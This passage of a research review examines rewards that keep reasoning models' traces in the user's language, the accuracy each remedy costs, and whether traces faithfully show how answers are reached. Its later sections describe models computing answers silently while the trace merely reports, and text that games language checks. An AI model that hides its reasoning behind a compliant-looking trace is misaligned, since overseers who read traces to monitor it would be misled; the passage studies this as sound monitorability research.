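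Adding Korean alone did not help, and *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* calls multilingual training a crude safeguard. It is unclear why four languages worked when two did not. The English problems may have let the model use English without carrying it into Ukrainian. Ukrainian problems may also have been a smaller share of the training, so the switch had not happened yet.

### Experiments in which consistency costs accuracy

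Huang and colleagues report one of the largest losses. They gave accuracy and language consistency equal weight:

reward = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.5 × consistency

For the German-trained model, this reward and an instruction raised consistency on German questions from 0.0% to 99.9%, but average accuracy over six languages on a translated version of MATH500 fell from 61.4% to 52.0%. With the instruction alone, which had failed to produce any German, accuracy was 60.5%. The instruction did work for the Chinese-trained model, whose accuracy fell from 61.3% to 53.7%. Accuracy fell sharply only in the runs where the model started using its training language.

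The constrained model still scored much higher than the base model's 30.9%. It kept about two-thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning despite the language reward.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the loss with a German question about a bake sale. The unconstrained model reasons mostly in English, calculates revenue of $93 and subtracts $15 in costs to get the correct profit of $78. The model trained for consistency reasons in German, calculates revenue of $91 and answers $76. The error is arithmetic, and one example can't show that German caused it.

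Their results also suggest that language reversion comes from training on problems in the affected language. Only the models trained on Chinese or German problems stopped reasoning in those languages. A model trained only on English problems still reasoned in Chinese on 89.0% of Chinese questions and in German on 96.2% of German ones. That fits the account of GRPO given earlier, since GRPO can favor English traces over German ones only in groups of answers that contain both.

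#### Blocking a language during generation

Training experiments change the model as well as its language. Li and colleagues instead blocked English words in an already trained model, QwQ-32B-Preview, while it worked on Chinese problems. Accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points (p = 0.0017). This is a large loss for the amount of text involved, since only about 4% of the model's tokens on these problems were in English before the block.

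On Gaokao Cloze, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese college entrance examination, the model instead did better when it had to stay in Chinese. Li and colleagues suggest that it reasons better in Chinese on such questions, which probably appeared mostly in Chinese in its training data, but switches to English out of habit.

They then tried to separate useful language switches from harmful ones. They generated answers with and without a switch at a given point and trained a small classifier to predict which switches would turn a wrong answer into a right one. Using this classifier to permit, block or force switches raised accuracy by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on Gaokao Cloze. These gains are modest and vary considerably with the choice of test problems, but they suggest that some mixing helps.

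Blocking words is a crude way to test those benefits, because a model that is about to write "undefined" has to continue with a word it considered less likely. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint itself may lower accuracy. A model trained to reason in Chinese would have learned to avoid these situations, so the 5.6-point loss probably overestimates how much accuracy the same model would lose with a good language reward.

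Wang and colleagues blocked whole scripts instead of languages while three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles. For questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, the models did worst in the question's own script. Forcing them to use the Latin alphabet raised accuracy on Hindi puzzles by 44% to 115% in relative terms. There was no such benefit for questions in English, French and Chinese, where the models did about as well in the native script as with no constraint.

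The French result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model restricted to Latin letters can still answer a French question entirely in English. The Hindi result is stronger evidence, since forbidding Latin letters rules out English.

#### Choosing a language for each question

If another language is sometimes better, any fixed language rule loses some accuracy. *x1* estimated this loss by training models to choose which language to reason in. For each training question, the researchers compared a trace in English with one in another language and kept whichever led to the better answer. On multilingual grade-school mathematics, choosing the language improved Qwen3-4B by 1.1 points and Qwen3-32B by less than half a point. The choice matters less for larger models because the gap between languages narrows as models grow.

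On questions about local customs, by contrast, the benefit of switching languages held steady across model sizes, and it came from reasoning in the language of the culture concerned. The models recalled fewer facts in those traces, but a larger share of those facts was correct. A rule that keeps the trace in the user's language might therefore improve accuracy on such questions, provided the user is asking about their own culture.

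*x1* also looked at language mixing within a trace. When the model had not switched its thinking language entirely, responses with more mixing than the original model's showed a net benefit of 0.26% on grade-school problems and 0.85% on AIME problems. Responses with less mixing showed net benefits of 0.21% and 0.11%, respectively. These correlations are very small.

### Experiments with little or no cost

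*What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) comes closest to a controlled test. It applied reinforcement learning to the same multilingual fine-tuned model in two separate runs, once for correctness alone and once with a reward for the target language. Accuracy was almost identical, at 60.5% and 60.1%, but the runs differed in whether the model answered in the target language.

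This result calls for caution because, before reinforcement learning, 21.1% of the model's non-English responses never finished, and both runs cut that to about half a percent or less. If much of the improvement came from learning to stop, a model could gain it in any language. Results may differ more between runs in which the model has to learn harder mathematics.

*Magistral* also reports that Mistral's small language bonus maintained performance on reasoning tasks. But most of the training problems were in English, where a model that already prefers English can earn the bonus without changing the language it reasons in. The report therefore does not rule out a real loss in the other languages.

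The table gives PCS's accuracy minus that of the model trained for accuracy alone, in percentage points, calculated from the results of Wang, Liu and colleagues.

| Model and test | French | Portuguese | Japanese | Korean | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, MMATH | +2.3 | +2.8 | +0.1 | −4.5 | −0.4 |
| 4B, MMLU-ProX | +0.9 | +0.8 | −3.7 | −3.6 | −3.9 |
| 8B, MMATH | +1.0 | −0.3 | −2.2 | −5.0 | −2.3 |
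| 8B, MMLU-ProX | +0.5 | −1.7 | −3.1 | −2.5 | −4.5 |

PCS did not lower accuracy in any of the four French comparisons, but it lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 5.0 points in every Korean one. The whole-response bonus lowered accuracy in every language on both tests, by 4 to 8 points on average.

After training for accuracy alone, the larger model reasoned mostly in English whatever the question's language, yet it solved 46.1% of the MMATH problems in English and only 40.0% on average in the other five languages. The language of the trace therefore can't explain most of that gap. The model may have misread the translated questions, or the translations may have been faulty. PCS averaged 38.3% in the five languages, so reasoning in the user's language lowered accuracy by less than two points more. Comparing PCS's Korean score with an English one would therefore overstate the loss from reasoning in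 Korean.

Training in other languages can also reduce accuracy in English. The whole-response bonus lowered the larger model's accuracy on English MMATH problems to 39.8%, while PCS kept it at 45.0%.

### Why the costs differ so much

Much of the variation in losses is explained by how well a model already reasons in the language. Losses are small or absent in French and Portuguese, larger in Korean, and largest for Hindi in the script experiments. Dobler and colleagues found that English reasoning still led by an average of 6.6 points when they trained on many languages together.

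Accuracy losses can also be larger on harder problems, though this pattern is less regular. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* compared two Qwen models trained on the same problems. One was fine-tuned on Korean solutions and kept about 95% of its words in Korean, while the other learned by reinforcement learning and switched to English. The fine-tuned model was 5.0 points less accurate on GSM8K and 15.8 points less accurate on the harder MATH500, although the models differed in training method as well as language. Wang and colleagues found that models also mix languages more on college mathematics than on elementary mathematics. But PCS lost no more accuracy on the competition problems of MMATH than on the easier MMLU-ProX questions.

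The results depend heavily on what the model can do before the reward is applied. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* started from a model that had already learned to reason in several languages. Huang and colleagues trained a base model to do mathematics and keep to German at the same time. PCS avoids that double task by tightening its target-language requirement in steps.

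The size of the language reward only partly explains the loss of accuracy. Huang and colleagues' heavy reward lowered accuracy substantially, but PCS and the whole-response bonus both give 0.1 for language, and their accuracy losses differ by several points. The conditions for earning the reward may matter more. In the early phase of training in *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, the model could earn the language reward without solving the problem. Between 44% and 82% of all the reward went to wrong answers, and language consistency became nearly perfect while accuracy stayed low. The researchers then restricted the language reward to answers that solved the task.

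None of this shows that a loss of accuracy is unavoidable. A model equally able in both languages would lose nothing by staying in one, except the occasional convenient foreign term. But for current small models working in Korean or Ukrainian, it is safer to assume a loss of a few points, and cruder methods can cause much larger losses.

### The remedies side by side

The comparisons above omit the KL penalty and language filtering because no published experiment isolates their effects on language. Huang and colleagues tested rejection sampling that filtered only for correct answers. Averaged over ten languages, a model fine-tuned on correct responses from their German-trained model solved 66.8% of grade-school problems, compared with 71.5% for reinforcement learning and 46.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. Sampling and filtering can therefore preserve most of the accuracy of reinforcement learning,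 but a language filter might remove some of the best solutions.

A language-consistency reward can also score the wrong text. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) points out that CURE-Med, a method for medical questions in 13 languages, bases 30% of its reward on language consistency but checks only the final answer. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models usually answer in the user's language even when their traces mix several, so this check would miss most language mixing.

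The MMATH percentages in the table are the share of the 4-billion-parameter model's responses that are both correct and at least 90% in the target language. Losses are relative to training for accuracy alone. The last column separates failures that researchers have observed from those that are only possible in principle.

| Remedy | Where it acts | What it needs | Measured effect | Main way to defeat it |
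|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Prompt | One sentence | 0.0% on MMATH | Observed: the model ignores it |
| Forced opening | Start of the trace | One word per language | 20.1% on MMATH | Observed: the right language with much weaker reasoning |
| Narrower sampling | Responses generated for training | A changed setting | About 81% Ukrainian; 5 to 7 points lost on GSM8K | Possible: switches at points where English is already likely |
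| Several training languages | Training problems | Translated problems | 80% Ukrainian with four languages, 0% with two | Observed: the model switches anyway |
| Cold-start fine-tuning | Starting model | Readable traces | 6.9% on MMATH | Observed: repetition, and a return to English under later training |
| KL penalty | Each update | A consistent reference model | Not isolated | Possible: drift in small steps as the reference changes |
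| Word-share reward | Reward | A word counter | 82% Ukrainian; 8 points lost on GSM8K | Possible: padding or transliteration |
| Whole-response reward | Reward | A language classifier | 20.2% on MMATH with a small bonus | Observed in M-Thinker: mixed text that passes as one language |
| PCS | Reward and starting model | A classifier and partly translated traces | 32.3% on MMATH | Possible: mixing within a line |
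| Rejection sampling | Fine-tuning data | Many responses and a language test | Not isolated | Possible: traces wholly in the wrong language pass a test for mixing |

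## Whether a trace in the right language shows how the answer was reached

The comparisons so far measured which language a trace is in and whether the answer is correct. People who read a trace usually want to know how the model reached its answer. The trace can show them this only if it is in a language they know, they can follow it, and the model relied on it. Researchers call this last property faithfulness.

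Suppose a Korean user asks how many pencils there are in three boxes of 12 plus 5 loose ones. The trace, in Korean, reads "Three boxes of 12 make 36. Adding 5 gives 41," and the model answers 41. The model still answers 41 if someone deletes the trace, or changes the 36 to 38 and the 41 to 43, so it evidently computed the answer without those sentences. A language reward would give the original trace its full score, and a reader would find nothing wrong with it, so only experiments on the model can expose the problem.

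Some scores combine a trace's legibility with whether it is in the same language as the question. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to grade traces from 0 to 4 for legibility. A trace in a different language from the question scores 0, the same as gibberish. A separate coverage score measures whether the trace contains every step a reader would need. In one example, the question asks in English for the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4. A complete solution in German gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage, while a trace containing only the statement that √25 must be computed gets 4 for legibility and 2 for coverage.

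Legibility and coverage scores don't measure faithfulness, which Emmons and colleagues think no one can yet measure directly. DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2% for legibility and 98.1% for coverage on hard problems that it solved. But the problems came from English-language benchmarks such as AIME, so these scores are weak evidence about its traces in Korean or Thai.

Whether a trace covers enough steps also depends on who reads it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a trace can be coherent from line to line and still skip a step that only a strong model could fill in.

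### Exchanging traces between languages

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tests faithfulness across languages. Zhao, Liu and colleagues examined eight models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, including six distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models. They used general-knowledge questions in 15 languages and 250 grade-school math problems in 11.

They controlled the language with an instruction or a forced opening, not with a reward. To measure compliance, they split each trace into sentences and used a classifier, GlotLID, to identify each sentence's language. The table shows some of their results on the general-knowledge questions. Each cell gives the share of sentences in the question's language, with accuracy in brackets.

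| Model and language | Instruction | Forced opening |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen-32B, Korean | 15% (70%) | 97% (70%) |
| Distilled Qwen-32B, French | 5% (73%) | 97% (75%) |
| Distilled Qwen-14B, Bengali | 2% (56%) | 94% (34%) |
| Qwen3-14B, Swahili | 2% (48%) | 96% (24%) |

The largest distilled Qwen model switched its traces almost completely to Korean and French with little effect on accuracy. It may reason equally well in those languages, or the traces may have contributed little to its answers, and accuracy alone cannot show which is true.

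The team then gave the distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model a mathematics problem in one language with the trace it had written for the same problem in another, and asked for the answer immediately. The model solved 87% of the Chinese problems with its own Chinese traces but 40% with its Telugu traces. It solved 87% of the Telugu problems with Chinese traces and 38% with Telugu ones. The answers therefore depended far more on the trace than on the language of the question.

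Bad traces could fail because they are in Telugu or because their reasoning is wrong. To separate the two, Zhao and colleagues translated the traces into English before exchanging them. They report that Swahili and Telugu traces usually worked better in English, but their figures support this only for Swahili, where accuracy rose by at most three points. Telugu traces did worse after translation for ten of the eleven question languages. Since translation helped so little, most of the weakness was apparently in the reasoning.

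However, a finished trace usually states the answer, so a model can do well on this test by copying that answer. The test shows that the model reads the trace, but not that the earlier steps led to the conclusion.

### Deleting and altering steps

In two further tests, Zhao and colleagues damaged the model's own traces on the mathematics problems. In one, they deleted the first, middle or last third of the trace. In the other, they changed a number in the trace's last sentence and checked whether the model gave the altered number as its answer. The table shows how often it did.

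| Model | English | German | French | Chinese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen-7B | 56% | 57% | 46% | 71% | 59% |
| Distilled Qwen-32B | 12% | 43% | 46% | 59% | 61% |
| Distilled Llama-70B | 24% | 26% | 34% | 7% | 56% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 3% |

The team concludes that models rely more on their traces in other languages than in English. If so, a reward that moves reasoning from English to Korean might make traces more faithful. But English clearly had the lowest rate in only two of the eight models, the distilled Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. A model that is weak in Thai may also copy a wrong number because it fails to detect that the number contradicts the rest of the trace. Copying shows faithfulness only in the narrow sense that the answer depends on the last line.

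The Qwen3 models almost never copied the wrong number, possibly because they relied more on the earlier steps than on the altered one. The team suspects that the models had seen the problems during training. But deleting the last third of the trace eliminated 72% to 89% of their correct answers, depending on the language, and a model that had memorized the answers should still have gotten them right.

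### Answers that precede the trace

The pencil example assumed that a model can reach the answer before writing any reasoning. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, measured how often this happens. They cut off traces at regular intervals, asked three distilled Qwen models for the answer, and checked whether the correct answer already appeared in the part they kept. With no trace, the largest model solved about a fifth of the grade-school problems on the first try in languages such as English, French and Chinese.

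They summarized the results in a latent reasoning score:

latent reasoning score = ∫₀¹ a(r) × [1 − g(r)] dr

Here r is the fraction of the trace given to the model, and a(r) is the model's accuracy with that fraction. Among the problems the model solves, g(r) is the share for which the given text already contains the answer. The score is high when the model often answers correctly before the answer appears in the trace.

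For the 32-billion-parameter model, the score on grade-school problems was 0.53 in English, 0.51 in French, 0.46 in Thai and 0.30 in Swahili. On translated AIME problems, it was 0.06 in English and at most 0.04 in any other language. Low accuracy on AIME accounts for part of the drop, because the score can't exceed average accuracy over the cut points. But in English the score as a share of that accuracy also fell, from about 70% to a third, so the model seems to need to write out its work on hard problems.

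Some of the early answers came from memory. When Liu and colleagues changed one number in problems that the models had solved without a trace, the models still gave the original answer about 30% of the time. If a model recalls a correct answer or computes it silently, the trace did not produce that answer.

Many of the experiments with language rewards used grade-school arithmetic, where a model may be able to write its trace in Ukrainian or Korean without needing the trace to find the answer. The models in those runs were mostly smaller, and smaller models did this less in Liu and colleagues' tests. Even so, competition problems are a better test of whether a reward changes the language of the reasoning itself.

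The answer can also appear early in the trace. On grade-school problems, Nemotron-32B, another model Liu and colleagues tested, often wrote the right answer in the first fifth of its steps and then continued with long reflections. The model may be checking its answer in those reflections, but they can't show how it first found the answer.

### Inside the PCS model

Wang, Liu and colleagues examined how their PCS training affected the model internally. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents the text as lists of numbers. The team compared these representations for English and target-language sentences using a score from Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues' *MEXA* (2024).

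MEXA needs a set of n sentences in two languages. If cᵢⱼ is the similarity between the i-th Korean sentence and the j-th English one, then

MEXA = share of sentences i for which cᵢᵢ > cᵢⱼ and cᵢᵢ > cⱼᵢ for every j ≠ i

A score of 0.80 on 100 sentences means that, for 80 of them, the sentence and its translation are more similar to each other than either is to any other sentence in the opposite language. If the similarities were random, each pair would have a 1-in-199 chance of passing.

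In the middle layers, PCS scored about as high as the model trained for accuracy alone, which reasons mostly in English, and higher than the model with a small whole-response bonus. In the upper layers, which largely determine the wording of the output, PCS scored lowest of the methods compared. Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that PCS keeps its representations close to English reasoning while writing in the target language. They published the scores only as curves and did not say which sentences they used.

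This result may mean that the Korean trace is a translation of a computation that resembles English. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) found signs of this in four models by converting their middle-layer representations into the nearest words. As Llama-3.1-70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared before the French ones, but grammatical words such as "du" did not appear in English first. For Mandarin, the share of words that appeared in English first ranged from 41% in Aya-23, the most multilingual of the four models, to 71% in Gemma 2. None of the four was a reasoning model, and they were writing sentences, not solving problems.

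The other reading is that the computation isn't in any particular language, and English and Korean are two ways of expressing it. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) found that English words dominate the middle-to-upper layers of LLaMA2, while the mix in BLOOM is more varied. It argues that models use a shared space of concepts. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) lists earlier studies on both sides.

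The MEXA score can't show which reading is right, because swapping English and Korean gives the same number. A high score shows that the two languages' representations match, but not that Korean depends on English. Comparing Korean directly with Thai would reveal more. Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison in the distilled Qwen models. German representations stayed close to English ones even on problems the models got wrong, while Swahili representations were less close to English and relatively closer to other languages. The right reading may therefore differ between languages.

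PCS may have scored higher on MEXA than the small bonus simply because it handles the target languages better. Kargaran and colleagues designed MEXA to predict how well a model performs in a language, and its scores correlated at 0.90 with test results.

The trace could be faithful under either reading. A model could express English-like steps accurately in Korean, and each Korean sentence would then become part of the input for the next step. Faithfulness depends on whether changing a sentence changes the reasoning that follows, and comparing representations does not test this.

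### Rewarding the form of a trace

A general objection to language rewards is that any reward on the trace trains the model to produce text that looks right. For this reason, Emmons and colleagues advise against training on their legibility and coverage scores, citing Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once it is a target.

One can reply that a language reward constrains only the form of the trace. Two Korean traces with the same share of Korean words earn the same language reward, even if one shows that the model guessed and the other hides it. A reward for sounding careful would favor one of them, and so would M-Thinker's judge, which gives points for particular intermediate results whether or not the model used them. DeepSeek's formula and the PCS reward create no such incentive to invent or hide a step.

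The reply holds if the model can reason equally well in the required language. If it reasons better in English than in Korean, it can earn both rewards without fooling the language detector, either by learning to reason better in Korean or by doing more of the reasoning silently and using the Korean text to report on it. Both approaches earn the same reward if the answers are equally good. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that silent reasoning is realistic on easy problems but rarely on hard ones. Fine-tuning on traces that another model has rewritten carries a similar risk, because it also teaches the wording of reasoning that took place elsewhere.

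The best evidence on rewards for traces comes from experiments that were not about the trace's language. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for writing traces that other models could follow. They cut each trace after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines and had three other models continue from each point. The reward was the number of continuations, out of nine, that reached the original model's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

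To test faithfulness, they added a hint such as "I think the answer is Option A" to each question. When the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the response acknowledged it. They also measured how much of the trace the model needed before it could answer, and had another language model grade legibility. The table gives changes from the original Qwen3-14B in points on a 100-point scale, averaged over four sets of reasoning problems.

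| Training | Accuracy | Hint acknowledged | Trace needed | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers | +2.8 | −2.3 | −4.0 | −2.1 |
| Reward for traces others can follow | −3.2 | +4.1 | +5.4 | +1.5 |
| Same, plus fine-tuning on correct answers | +1.8 | +2.5 | +3.3 | +0.9 |
| Reward for acknowledging hints | −4.9 | +12.6 | −4.0 | Not reported |

The last row supports the objection, because the model learned to mention hints far more often but relied less on its trace and became less accurate. The second row counts against the strongest version of the objection, because a reward on the trace also improved measures it did not target. In the first row, rewarding only correct answers made the trace less legible and less faithful, so a trace can get worse even when the reward ignores it.

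Like M-Thinker's judge, this reward would not keep a trace in one language, because the models that continue the trace may be multilingual. Developers would still need to either add a language reward or continue the trace with models that work only in the target language.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trains models so that the information needed for the answer passes through the trace instead of going straight from the question to the answer. This improved measures of faithfulness on arithmetic, code repair and mathematics problems, but the training did not use a language reward either.

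No published experiment appears to isolate how a language reward affects faithfulness. A test would ideally start with a model that keeps to its language with or without the reward, as the Greek model did. Otherwise, the model trained without the reward might switch to English, and its traces would then differ in language as well as in training. Researchers could train two copies on competition problems, only one of them with the reward, and then delete or alter steps in the traces of both.
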